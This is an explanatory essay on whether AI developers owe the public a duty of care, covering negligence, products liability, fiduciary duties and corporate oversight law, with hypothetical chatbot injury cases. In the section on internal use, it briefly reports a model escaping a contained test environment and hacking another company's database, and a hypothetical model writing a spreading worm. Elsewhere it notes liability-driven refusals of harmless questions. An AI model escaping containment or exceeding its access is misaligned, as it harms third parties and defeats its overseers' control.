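# Do AI developers owe the public a duty of care?

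## How the law assigns responsibility for harm

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid causing foreseeable harm to others. A driver owes one to pedestrians, and a doctor owes a more demanding one to patients. In the past few years, injured people and bereaved families have begun to sue the companies behind AI chatbots. Their suits raise the question of whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, owe such a duty to the public. These developers, also called labs, have published promises about how they will test and restrain their models, and part of the question is whether a court can hold them to those promises.

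The law assigns responsibility for harm mostly through tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law in the United States is largely state law and that judges built most of it case by case. A developer therefore faces some fifty versions of it. The relevant kinds of liability are negligence, products liability, strict liability and liability for breach of a fiduciary duty. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

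### One death, four elements

In a hypothetical case, a man with back pain asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller he can safely take in a day. The chatbot gives a number four times the true limit. He takes that many, his liver fails and he dies. His daughter sues the developer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to meet a duty of care. She must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

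The judge decides whether a duty exists, and the starting point favours the person suing. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. The duty covers anyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. A user who asks a chatbot about a dose and acts on the answer is clearly a foreseeable victim. People who never used the chatbot are a harder case. Courts are also much less willing to recognise a duty where the only loss is money or distress, so if the man had instead lost his savings on the chatbot's advice, the claim might have failed at this first step.

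Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of reasonable care. A wrong answer from the chatbot does not prove breach by itself, because the conduct in question is the company's. The daughter has to point to something the developer did or failed to do, such as never testing the model on dosage questions or ignoring earlier reports of the same error. California courts instruct jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if the company broke a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of injury, or fell short of its industry's customs, courts treat that as strong evidence of breach.

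To prove causation, the daughter must show that her father would have lived but for the breach, and that the breach is connected to his death directly enough for a court to hold the company responsible. The second requirement usually depends on whether the company could have anticipated such an injury. If the breach was skipping a round of safety tests, she must show that the tests would have exposed the dosage error and that the company would then have fixed it or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, regards this as a serious obstacle because nobody can trace a particular answer back through the inner workings of a model.

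Ramakrishnan thinks the obstacle is smaller than it looks, because courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of people with good claims. One of his examples, *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), resembles the invented case. It concerned a woman whose doctors had prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This would help the daughter, but judges decide case by case whether to relax the rule, so she could not count on it.

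Damage is easy to establish here, since a death plainly qualifies. A court can compensate her for financial losses and for harms that are harder to value, such as pain and suffering, and it can add punitive damages in egregious cases. The developer may argue that her father was partly to blame, perhaps because the correct limit was printed on the packet. In most states that argument would reduce the award rather than defeat the claim.

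### When a precaution is required

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it exact came from the federal judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before and had no excuse for his absence. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

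B < P × L

It was fair to expect the barge's owner to keep an attendant aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor. The attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, but he could have called over two tugs whose pumps would have kept it afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but no share of the other losses.

Lawyers and economists usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time, so that P becomes the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose the developer could check every answer about medicines against a pharmacy database for $2 million a year. The check would lower the annual chance of harm worth $500 million (many deaths taken together) from 1.0% to 0.4%.

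- Expected harm without the safeguard: 1.0% × $500 million = $5 million a year
- Expected harm with it: 0.4% × $500 million = $2 million a year
- Expected harm avoided: $3 million a year

The safeguard costs $2 million and saves an expected $3 million, so omitting it is a breach. If it had lowered the chance only to 0.7%, it would have saved an expected $1.5 million, and the company could have omitted it without being negligent.

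Under Hand's formula, developers must spend a great deal on safety when the possible harm is catastrophic. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer facing a possible harm of $200 billion. A $50 million safety programme would reduce the risk to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme would reduce it to 0.1%. The second programme costs $150 million more but reduces expected harm by a further $800 million, so the developer must pay for it.

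The burden of a precaution also includes lost usefulness, not just engineering costs. Ramakrishnan gives another example, in which a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses. A model that refuses all of them will never suggest a fatal dose, but it will also be useless to a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning. A court weighing the precaution should count that loss as part of the burden.

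The probability is the weakest part of this calculation. Frontier developers have nothing comparable to car makers' records of millions of journeys, partly because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that no one can list all the ways it might go wrong. Developers often cannot discover everything a model can do before they release it, since users later find better ways of drawing out its abilities, and others may retrain it or attach it to new software. If the best estimate is that the pharmacy check removes between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points of risk, the expected saving is between $0.5 million and $4.5 million. The check's $2 million cost falls within that range, so the formula cannot show whether the check is worth its cost.

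Negligence law may even make the numbers for Hand's test harder to get. A company that investigates a danger can cite its diligence as proof of care, but it also creates a record that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage the testing on which any estimate depends. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, warns that jurors with no technical training may have to judge which tests and safeguards were reasonable ten years earlier, when the field was still very young. In practice, jurors do not do the calculation. California's instruction on reasonable care contains no formula, and judges and lawyers use Hand's test mainly to organise the argument.

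### The same death under other rules

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from a product that is defective in design, manufacture or warnings. In the leading California case on design, *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), falling lumber had injured a worker as he scrambled away from the loader he was operating, and he blamed the loader's design. Justice Tobriner's opinion for the court held that a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Jurors must evaluate the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

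California's model jury instructions show how much this helps the daughter. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003) requires her to prove that the company was negligent in designing or supplying the product. The council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2003), which covers the consumer-expectation test, instead requires her to prove that the chatbot did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. She can do so even if her father misused it, as long as the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The other elements are much the same: the company made or distributed the product, she suffered harm, and the failure was a substantial factor in that harm. Before the consumer-expectation test can apply, a judge must agree that ordinary users can form safety expectations about such a product, which seems likely for a chatbot that presents a lethal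 dose as a safe one.

The second test, which weighs risks against benefits, brings her closer to negligence again. She must show that the design caused the death, and the developer must then prove that the design was not defective. The weighing is much like Hand's, and a California appeals court remarked in 1998 that negligence and products liability claims merge in design cases. Warnings are similar, so products liability is "strict" only in part. When the Judicial Council of California revisited its failure-to-warn instruction in 2011, the instruction covered only risks that the maker knew of or that the science of the day could have revealed.

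Products liability applies only to a product that has reached someone through sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in an early ruling. If a model does damage while the developer is still using it only in-house, negligence law applies instead.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Its purest form covers abnormally dangerous activities, which LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual activities that generate a high risk of harm even when the people involved take reasonable care. Storing explosives in a town is the standard example. The daughter would have to persuade a judge that releasing the chatbot is such an activity and then prove that it caused the death. The developer's testing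 record, however good, would be no defence. She would very probably fail to persuade the judge, because courts are reluctant to add activities to the category and rarely apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. Answering questions about painkillers is also much less dangerous than storing explosives, though some scholars want the category to include the most dangerous abilities of advanced AI.

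A fiduciary duty is a duty to act loyally in another's interest, as a trustee or a lawyer must. The daughter must first prove that the company had undertaken to act on her father's behalf, or that he had entrusted his interests to it in a way the law recognises. Then she must prove that the company was disloyal and that this caused a loss. A mistaken dose fits this kind of claim badly because an honest error is ordinarily a failure of care, not loyalty. She would have a better claim if the company had tuned the chatbot to promote a sponsor's tablets. A fiduciary claim is harder to prove, but it offers an unusual remedy, since a court can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profits even when the victim's loss is small.

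### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Under American law, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. They generally have no duty to remove a danger they didn't create, so a passer-by who watches a stranger drown is generally not liable, even if a rescue would have been easy. Some relationships are exceptions and carry a duty to protect, such as a school's relationship with its pupils. Someone who takes on a protective task may also be liable for doing it carelessly, under a rule known as negligent undertaking.

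The chatbot that told the father how many pills would kill him put him in danger, so the developer can hardly call itself a bystander. In a different version of the case, he already has the pills and types that he means to swallow them all, and the chatbot replies blandly and alerts nobody. The developer will argue that it only failed to prevent a death it had done nothing to cause. The daughter will argue that the company released a product for intimate conversation, knew that people in despair would use it, and left out the monitoring that would have made it safe. She will say this omission is part of how the company ran a risky activity, just as failing to brake is part of how someone drives.

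Neither description is obviously wrong, and much can depend on which one the judge accepts. Ramakrishnan discusses a mixed case, in which a model gives suicidal users information that helps them die and the developer has not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected their distress. He accepts that courts might set a high bar for such claims, but he would not have them reject them all.

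### From complaint to verdict

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the daughter says what happened and what law the company broke. Its claims are only allegations, even if it quotes chat logs and internal emails at length, because the developer has not yet answered and no one has tested the evidence.

The company usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss the case, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the daughter's allegations are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy for them. If the daughter wins, her claim is legally possible, but the judge has not found that the company was at fault, or even that the chatbot gave the answer she alleges. A dismissal does not show that the company was careful, because the judge may have decided only that it owed no duty on those facts.

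The two sides then gather evidence in a stage called discovery. Each must hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. Someone suing an AI company may see the company's test results or warnings from its staff for the first time at this stage. This material can show what the company knew and when, but it cannot by itself prove that the company breached its duty of care. Court orders often keep much of it from the public.

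Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any important fact. The judge reads the evidence in favour of the side opposing the request. Summary judgment can end the case, but a refusal means that a reasonable jury could still find for the side that opposed it.

No one decides what happened until trial. The daughter has to show that each element is more likely true than not, a far lower standard than in a criminal case. Juries commonly return a general verdict without reasons, so if the developer wins, outsiders may never learn whether the jurors thought it had been careful or doubted that its carelessness caused the death. A verdict binds the parties but not later courts. Appeals courts' rulings on points of law do bind the courts beneath them, so these rulings matter more to other developers than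 the size of any award.

Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the rest can take several years, sometimes decades, to reach one. In a settlement, the company pays and the daughter drops the suit, usually with no admission of fault and often on secret terms. She may be fully compensated, but no court decides whether the company owed her father a duty.

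## Whether developers owe care to people they have never dealt with

Unlike the man who asked about painkillers, many of the people a model can hurt will never have used it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Even if the hospital has a contract with the company that built the agent, the patient had none and may never have heard of the company.

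### A duty without a contract

In the nineteenth century the patient's family would usually have lost, because courts generally allowed a negligence claim against a manufacturer only from someone who had dealt with it directly. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). It held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully if the product is likely to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. California's Supreme Court followed in 1934, in a suit against a ladder company. Chief Justice Guerrero recounts this history in a separate opinion in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a drug case the same court decided that August.

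For a frontier developer, the modern argument has four steps:

1. Everyone owes the general duty of reasonable care described in the previous section. In California it has been part of the Civil Code since 1872, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated it as existing law when it considered a bill on AI and civil liability.
2. A company that trains a model and releases it, or puts it to work in-house, creates risks of physical harm that a reasonable company would foresee.
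3. The duty does not depend on a contract, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so it extends to strangers.
4. Terms of service can limit the claims of people who accept them, but a stranger has accepted nothing.

So the hospital's contract might cap what the hospital can recover from the developer without limiting the family's claim. An analysis of the same bill for the California Legislature gives a similar example, in which a company skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money and a car using the software hits a pedestrian. The analysis concludes that the company owes a duty to "consumers and the general public", but it is an illustration for legislators and does not bind courts. In an early chatbot case in Florida, the federal judge considered whether the companies' conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk", according to the blog AI Laws.

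The law professor Bryan Choi notes that defendants in most negligence cases do not contest duty. But in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) expects some exceptions. Companies offer many AI services free to anyone, and a few of the people hurt may be so remote from the release that a court will find the developer owed them no duty of care.

### California's test for exceptions

California courts start from the general duty and then decide whether to exempt a whole category of conduct from it. They use a list of factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 decision of the state Supreme Court. *Gilead* is a recent and unusually thorough application of those factors. The plaintiffs said that an HIV drug they had taken had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They accepted that the drug was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had held back a safer one to protect its profits.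 Justice Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, concluded that a drug maker owes no duty of care when it decides whether and when to market a possibly safer alternative.

Judges must apply the factors to a type of conduct and leave the particular company's motives to the jury. For a frontier developer, the type of conduct might be releasing a general-purpose model without reasonable tests and safeguards against physical injury.

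Foreseeability matters most, and judges assess it on what was known at the time. The labs themselves have supplied much of the evidence of what they knew, and Ramakrishnan collects several examples. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities. Its co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that Chinese open-source models would follow within a year and a half. *Gilead* repeats an old caution that everything looks foreseeable in hindsight, but these warnings came before the harms they describe. Because judges look at developers as a class, a lab that stayed silent could hardly claim not to have known what its competitors were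 announcing.

However, a warning about biological weapons does not show that anyone could foresee a muddled operating list, so much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Abungu wants courts to accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), even if no one could have predicted the particular chain of events. Abungu argues that developers chose to build systems they cannot fully explain, trading predictability for performance, and that this choice should not excuse them from liability. The argument seems right for a company that sells an agent to hospitals, but weaker for a developer whose free model a stranger has heavily retrained. California judges already assess foreseeability by category when deciding whether a duty exists, so the proposal would change more in states where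 judges examine the detailed facts first.

The certainty of the injury matters mainly when the harm is intangible, such as distress, because a death or a burn easily satisfies this factor.

Judges also consider how closely the conduct is connected to the injury. In *Gilead* the connection was remote, because the safer drug might have failed its later trials, the regulator might have refused it, or a doctor might have preferred the old one. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. The connection is much closer when an AI agent misorders a hospital's operating list and a patient is harmed. Deliberate misuse is a harder case, since a criminal's decision comes between the AI's release and the injury. But Groban treats other people's conduct as weakening the connection only if it is independent of the defendant's negligence. If the negligence was leaving out a safeguard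 against criminals, the crime is not obviously independent of it.

To find moral blame for this purpose, courts look for more than ordinary carelessness or profit-seeking, such as knowledge of a hidden danger or control over a risk that the victim could not control. A lab that releases a model after its own tests reveal a serious danger could be blameworthy in this sense. Courts also consider whether the defendant could have done anything practical. Unlike Gilead, which could not approve its own drug, a developer has a practical option because it can delay its release.

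The next factor is the policy of preventing future harm. A duty makes careless companies pay damages, which ought to make them more careful, but the justices feared that drug makers would stop studying backup drugs if early results could later be used against them. Ramakrishnan has a similar fear about safety testing, as the previous section described. The situations differ somewhat, because a developer that avoids testing a model it plans to release gives a jury a reason to find it negligent.

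The burden to the defendant is the cost of taking care, not of paying damages. Gilead estimated that finishing trials and bringing the second drug to market would cost about $100 million, and the work took five years. Several labs already test for dangerous abilities and install safeguards, so a duty to do this reasonably well would add less to their costs. The burden would be much heavier if juries demanded long delays. Judges must also consider the consequences for the community, including the loss of useful services.

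Insurance is the factor most favourable to developers. Ramakrishnan thinks it is difficult to insure against the vast range of ways people might misuse or modify a general-purpose model. In 2012, California's Supreme Court similarly doubted that the maker of a non-defective component could insure against the dangers of every product that might be used with it.

A California court would probably keep the duty of care where a model malfunctions and physically injures someone. The outcome is less certain where someone deliberately misuses a model. Some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse on policy grounds. States have differed widely on this, and they may well differ on AI too.

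### Where products liability stops

*Gilead* raises another difficulty for people suing developers. Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that California manufacturers owe users any general duty beyond selling products free of defects, though the court did not decide the point. Guerrero would have decided it in the manufacturers' favour. If an AI model is a product, a plaintiff may therefore have to prove a defect even in a negligence claim. Otherwise, the general duty applies without that possible requirement. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. The ruling in *Gilead* itself would probably protect a lab that kept a safer model in development while still selling an older, non-defective one.

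Because products liability requires a sale or distribution, it also doesn't cover several kinds of harm that Ramakrishnan describes. If someone inside the company stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and used them to kill, a victim's family could still claim that the developer had guarded the weights carelessly. Courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant liable for someone else's crime, but they are often more willing to do so when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a lab that sends a model to a government for secret testing without proper precautions and loses it to a foreign adversary on the way.

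Many free model releases also fall outside products liability because they involve no commercial sale. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A court can still consider whether the release was careless, because negligence does not require a sale.

Internal use is perhaps the most important gap, because labs use their most powerful models in-house, mainly for AI research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case in 2024, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm spreads to millions of machines.

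A sound model can still be dangerous if the wrong people use it. If a lab vets a customer carelessly and then gives it special access to hazardous abilities, the fault lies in the choice of customer. Products liability focuses on the finished product and the interests of consumers, so Ramakrishnan would use it only to supplement negligence.

### Counting the benefits to others

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence liability both because it reaches across all these routes and because it can account for benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The same lessons help many other people do useful work, and the developer collects only part of what they gain. A court applying negligence can consider the harm and all of these benefits when deciding whether releasing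 the model in that form was justified.

Medical advice is a harder example. A chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient might die. Making the developer pay for every such death would discourage it from offering a service that also saves lives, which is one reason Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for AI in general. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable. He thinks the argument against strict liability is especially strong for general-purpose models, whose benefits are spread as widely as those of computers or the internet.

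Negligence law still produces some unwanted caution, because juries make mistakes and companies settle claims they might have won. Consumer chatbots, for instance, attract more claims than equally profitable services for businesses, since some of their users are mentally unwell. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early, sometimes by ruling that there was no duty. Courts already do this in other areas, and have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. However, a developer may not learn which risks it is responsible for until a judge decides.

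### When the loss is money or distress

Courts are reluctant to recognise a duty where the only loss is money or distress, which leaves a gap that Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black hole". In one of his examples, a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer. A human seller who defrauded the consumer would be liable, but the model is not a legal person and cannot be sued. The developer usually owes no duty to protect the consumer from purely financial loss, so the consumer may have no claim against anyone. The same can happen when a model foreseeably engages a child in sexualised conversation and causes severe distress without physical injury.

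He proposes enlarging the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. A summary of his article in The ALI Adviser gives the examples of theft, deceit and outrage (deliberately causing severe distress through extreme conduct). The developer would be liable only if it had been careless, not automatically liable for a model's "torts" as an employer is for those of its staff. As an alternative, he suggests a duty to guard against behaviour that clearly violates what consumers or the public expect of a safe model.

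Courts have restricted claims for financial loss partly because such losses can spread so widely. One faulty market forecast could cost millions of people money. Ramakrishnan's comparison with human wrongdoing would limit these claims, since an honest but mistaken forecast is neither fraud nor theft. The comparison is harder to apply where a wrong depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind. A human commits deceit by knowingly or recklessly saying something false, and courts would have to decide what the equivalent is in a model. They could instead consider what the model did and whether the developer should have prevented it, which is the question in a negligence case anyway. The proposal is attractive for clear cases such as the fraudulent sales agent, but it is not yet law.

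### Judging the builders

Choi also favours negligence, for a different reason. Much AI regulation depends on technical features, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, and products liability concentrates on unsafe features of the product. Choi thinks both draw attention away from the people who design, test and maintain these systems, and let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. A negligence court would examine what those people did. (California's vetoed SB 1047, which was awaiting the governor's decision when Choi wrote, would have put a duty of reasonable care on developers into a statute.)

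The usual standard is objective, so even an unpaid hobbyist who builds a model must know what a reasonably careful model-builder would know, including common techniques. Someone who cleans training data need not know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research. But following the industry's usual practice is not enough if the whole industry is careless.

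Courts judge doctors and lawyers differently, by the established customs of their profession. Where the profession is divided, a practitioner who follows a respectable minority is protected from liability. Choi thinks this customary standard may suit AI better, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are safest. It would not amount to self-regulation, since experts would have to testify in open court about what the industry actually does, and plainly unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

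A court could adopt this standard for AI engineers, but the comparison with medicine is incomplete. AI engineers need no licence to practise, although Choi doubts that a profession requires one. Malpractice insurance for them did not exist when Choi wrote, and insurers would have had to set its price by trial and error. Frontier AI has its own problem, because a handful of competing companies set most of its customs. If all of them rushed their testing, a customary standard might excuse them all, even though the heart patient never had a chance to choose a more cautious company. The ordinary standard protects strangers better. The professional standard might still help some plaintiffs, because the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss does not apply to professional malpractice.

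The company would normally pay under either standard, since employers are liable for harm their staff carelessly cause at work. Choi warns that labs might try to avoid this liability by giving more work to independent contractors.

### Objections to a general duty

The most obvious worry is unlimited liability, since a single model can have hundreds of millions of users, each of whom can affect other people. But a duty of care is only the first element of a claim, and courts can still reject claims for injuries that are too remote. Judges have also sometimes limited liability they considered "enormous" or "indeterminate". These controls are probably enough for physical injury. They are less reassuring if courts extend the duty to financial loss and distress, so that extension needs a firm boundary, such as Ramakrishnan's comparison with human wrongs.

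Some people in the industry object that a general-purpose model is too far removed from any one harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the underlying models. This is persuasive in some cases. If a university carelessly retrains a sound model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient is harmed, the university should be liable unless the developer had reason to distrust it. But Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for misuse and modification indefensible, and it is hard to see why a developer should escape liability for a danger that was in the model it released and that a reasonable test would have found. Choi also rejects the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the connection between the developer and the harm, because the developer chose to release something volatile without proper controls.

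Proving the connection is a harder problem. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. A model that runs on the developer's servers can leave records of its use, while a downloadable one may leave none, so the riskier kind of release can make a claim harder to prove. Negligence law only partly offsets this, by allowing a jury to treat a reckless method of release as carelessness.

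AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) questions whether judges have the expertise for such cases and warns that their rulings could shape AI in unintended ways. Ramakrishnan replies that courts need not understand how a model works internally, just as they need not understand the neuroscience of a careless driver. They can examine company policies, test results, release decisions and accident rates, with help from expert witnesses. That answers the objection for many cases, though *Gilead* shows that judges hesitate to second-guess some research decisions. A jury is better placed to judge whether a lab ignored a failed safety test than whether it should have spent two more years on a different design. Regulators are not an easy alternative, as the AI Frontiers article also questions the expertise of state officials.

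The same commentary calls heavy reliance on tort law premature because the norms of safe practice are still forming. Choi quotes a federal risk-management framework that supports this, stating that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks. But the leading developers are few and use similar methods, which should make agreement easier. Courts can also begin with the worst practices, such as releasing a powerful model with no safety testing, and leave closer questions until the field has settled. If courts waited, people injured in the meantime would bear the losses themselves.

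The strongest objection is that liability could deprive people of useful services. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, and a developer afraid of lawsuits may make its model refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer security. Courts applying Hand's test consider the value of those answers, and judges can dismiss weak claims before trial. These protections are incomplete because a company must decide what its model will answer long before a court rules on whether that decision was reasonable.

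## Whether developers owe a fiduciary duty to users or to the public

The general duty of care leaves a developer free to pursue its own interests, as long as it does so carefully. A fiduciary gives up some of that freedom. Courts usually treat a relationship as fiduciary when one person entrusts something important to another, gives them discretion over it, and depends on their honesty or skill. For instance, a client often cannot tell good legal advice from bad, so the law requires the lawyer to be loyal as well as competent.

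A duty of loyalty forbids some conduct that a duty of care allows. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) retells an example, the 1928 New York case *Meinhard v. Salmon*. Meinhard and Salmon had joined together to lease and develop a property. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. Salmon had not been careless, and between strangers his conduct would have been ordinary business. But Judge Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary must show "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", and the court held that Salmon had breached his fiduciary duty because the opportunity arose out of the partnership and he should have disclosed it.

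### Chatbots that people confide in

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that the law treat some digital companies as "information fiduciaries". Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Balkin argues that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe similar duties to the users whose personal data they collect, analyse and sell. Khan and Pozen (2019) set out this analogy in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* before criticising it. By the end of 2020 the idea had support in both American parties and had appeared in federal and state privacy bills, according to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020).

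Balkin developed the idea of a fiduciary duty to users for search engines and social networks, but it arguably suits chatbots better. Suppose a woman confides in a chatbot every night about her failing marriage and her drinking, and comes to depend on its answers. The company decides how the model responds and what happens to the transcripts. A duty of confidentiality would stop the company from selling those transcripts to an insurer. A duty of care would add little to negligence law, which already covers a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user.

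A duty of loyalty would give users more protection than a duty of care alone. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to keep subscribers, and the chatbot begins to steer a user away from a counsellor who might replace it. She may suffer no physical injury, so her negligence claim would probably fail, but a loyalty claim would depend on whose interests the company was serving. The duty need not cover every user, since someone who asks for a pasta recipe hasn't entrusted the company with anything. It fits best where the company invites users to confide in it, as the maker of a companion app does.

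She might also have a claim for constructive fraud, which California law already recognises. A plaintiff must prove a fiduciary or confidential relationship, a breach of it (by act, omission or concealment), reliance, and damage, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The woman would have trouble proving the relationship. The company would reply that she was typing into software whose terms of service disclaimed any professional role, and a judge might agree.

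### Users against shareholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School think the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of the companies it is meant for. Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling advertisements, real loyalty to users would require its directors to give up much of that income. Either the directors would neglect the shareholders, or courts would weaken the duty to users until it fit the business and no longer matched the duty doctors owe. Khan and Pozen also fear an "enervating complacency" in which lawmakers who adopt the fiduciary model feel less need to deal with the companies' market power or surveillance-based business models.

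In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin replies that directors serve shareholders within the limits of the law. They may not dump waste in a river even if dumping is profitable. If a statute required a company to be loyal to its users, directors would have to obey it too, and shareholders could not complain about the lost profits.

That seems right as a matter of corporate law, provided someone enacts the duty. It answers the point about incentives less well. A company funded by advertising would have a reason to interpret its duty of loyalty narrowly in thousands of small design decisions that users never see. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has less of this conflict, though it still profits from users who feel unable to stop. Courts could probably enforce a few specific prohibitions, such as a ban on hidden sponsorship in advice, more easily than a general duty to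 put users first.

### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

A much broader claim is that a developer owes loyalty to everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the next sentence, it said it expected to need a great deal of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise the broad benefit of its work. The clause therefore sets priorities, putting the mission ahead of the people who stood to profit.

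OpenAI has since put less weight on the phrase. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company's chief executive issued in April, keeps the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, but it doesn't mention a fiduciary duty. The Charter remains on the company's website.

Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can constrain anyone, and adds that members of the public could not sue to enforce it. Any legal force it has comes mostly from charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, and a nonprofit parent still controls the business. Under Delaware law, the state attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In practice, a person who thinks OpenAI has failed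 in its duty to humanity can write to the attorney general, who may or may not act.

### What corporate law provides

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If they breach these duties, a shareholder may bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Someone injured by the company's product can't bring a derivative suit on that basis, although she may have an ordinary negligence claim.

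The duty of oversight is the directors' duty that comes closest to addressing public safety. It is also called the *Caremark* duty, after *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company whose employees faced charges over payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness alone does not breach the duty, and most suits alleging a breach fail.

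*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception that matters for AI. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable, reasoning that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, and settled it for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to pursue their own claims.

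A frontier developer whose board never discussed dangerous model behaviour would be exposed to a suit for failure of oversight. A board with a safety committee that met and kept minutes would be much safer, even if its decisions were poor. Courts have also been more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that turned out badly, so these claims will probably become stronger as legislatures regulate frontier models.

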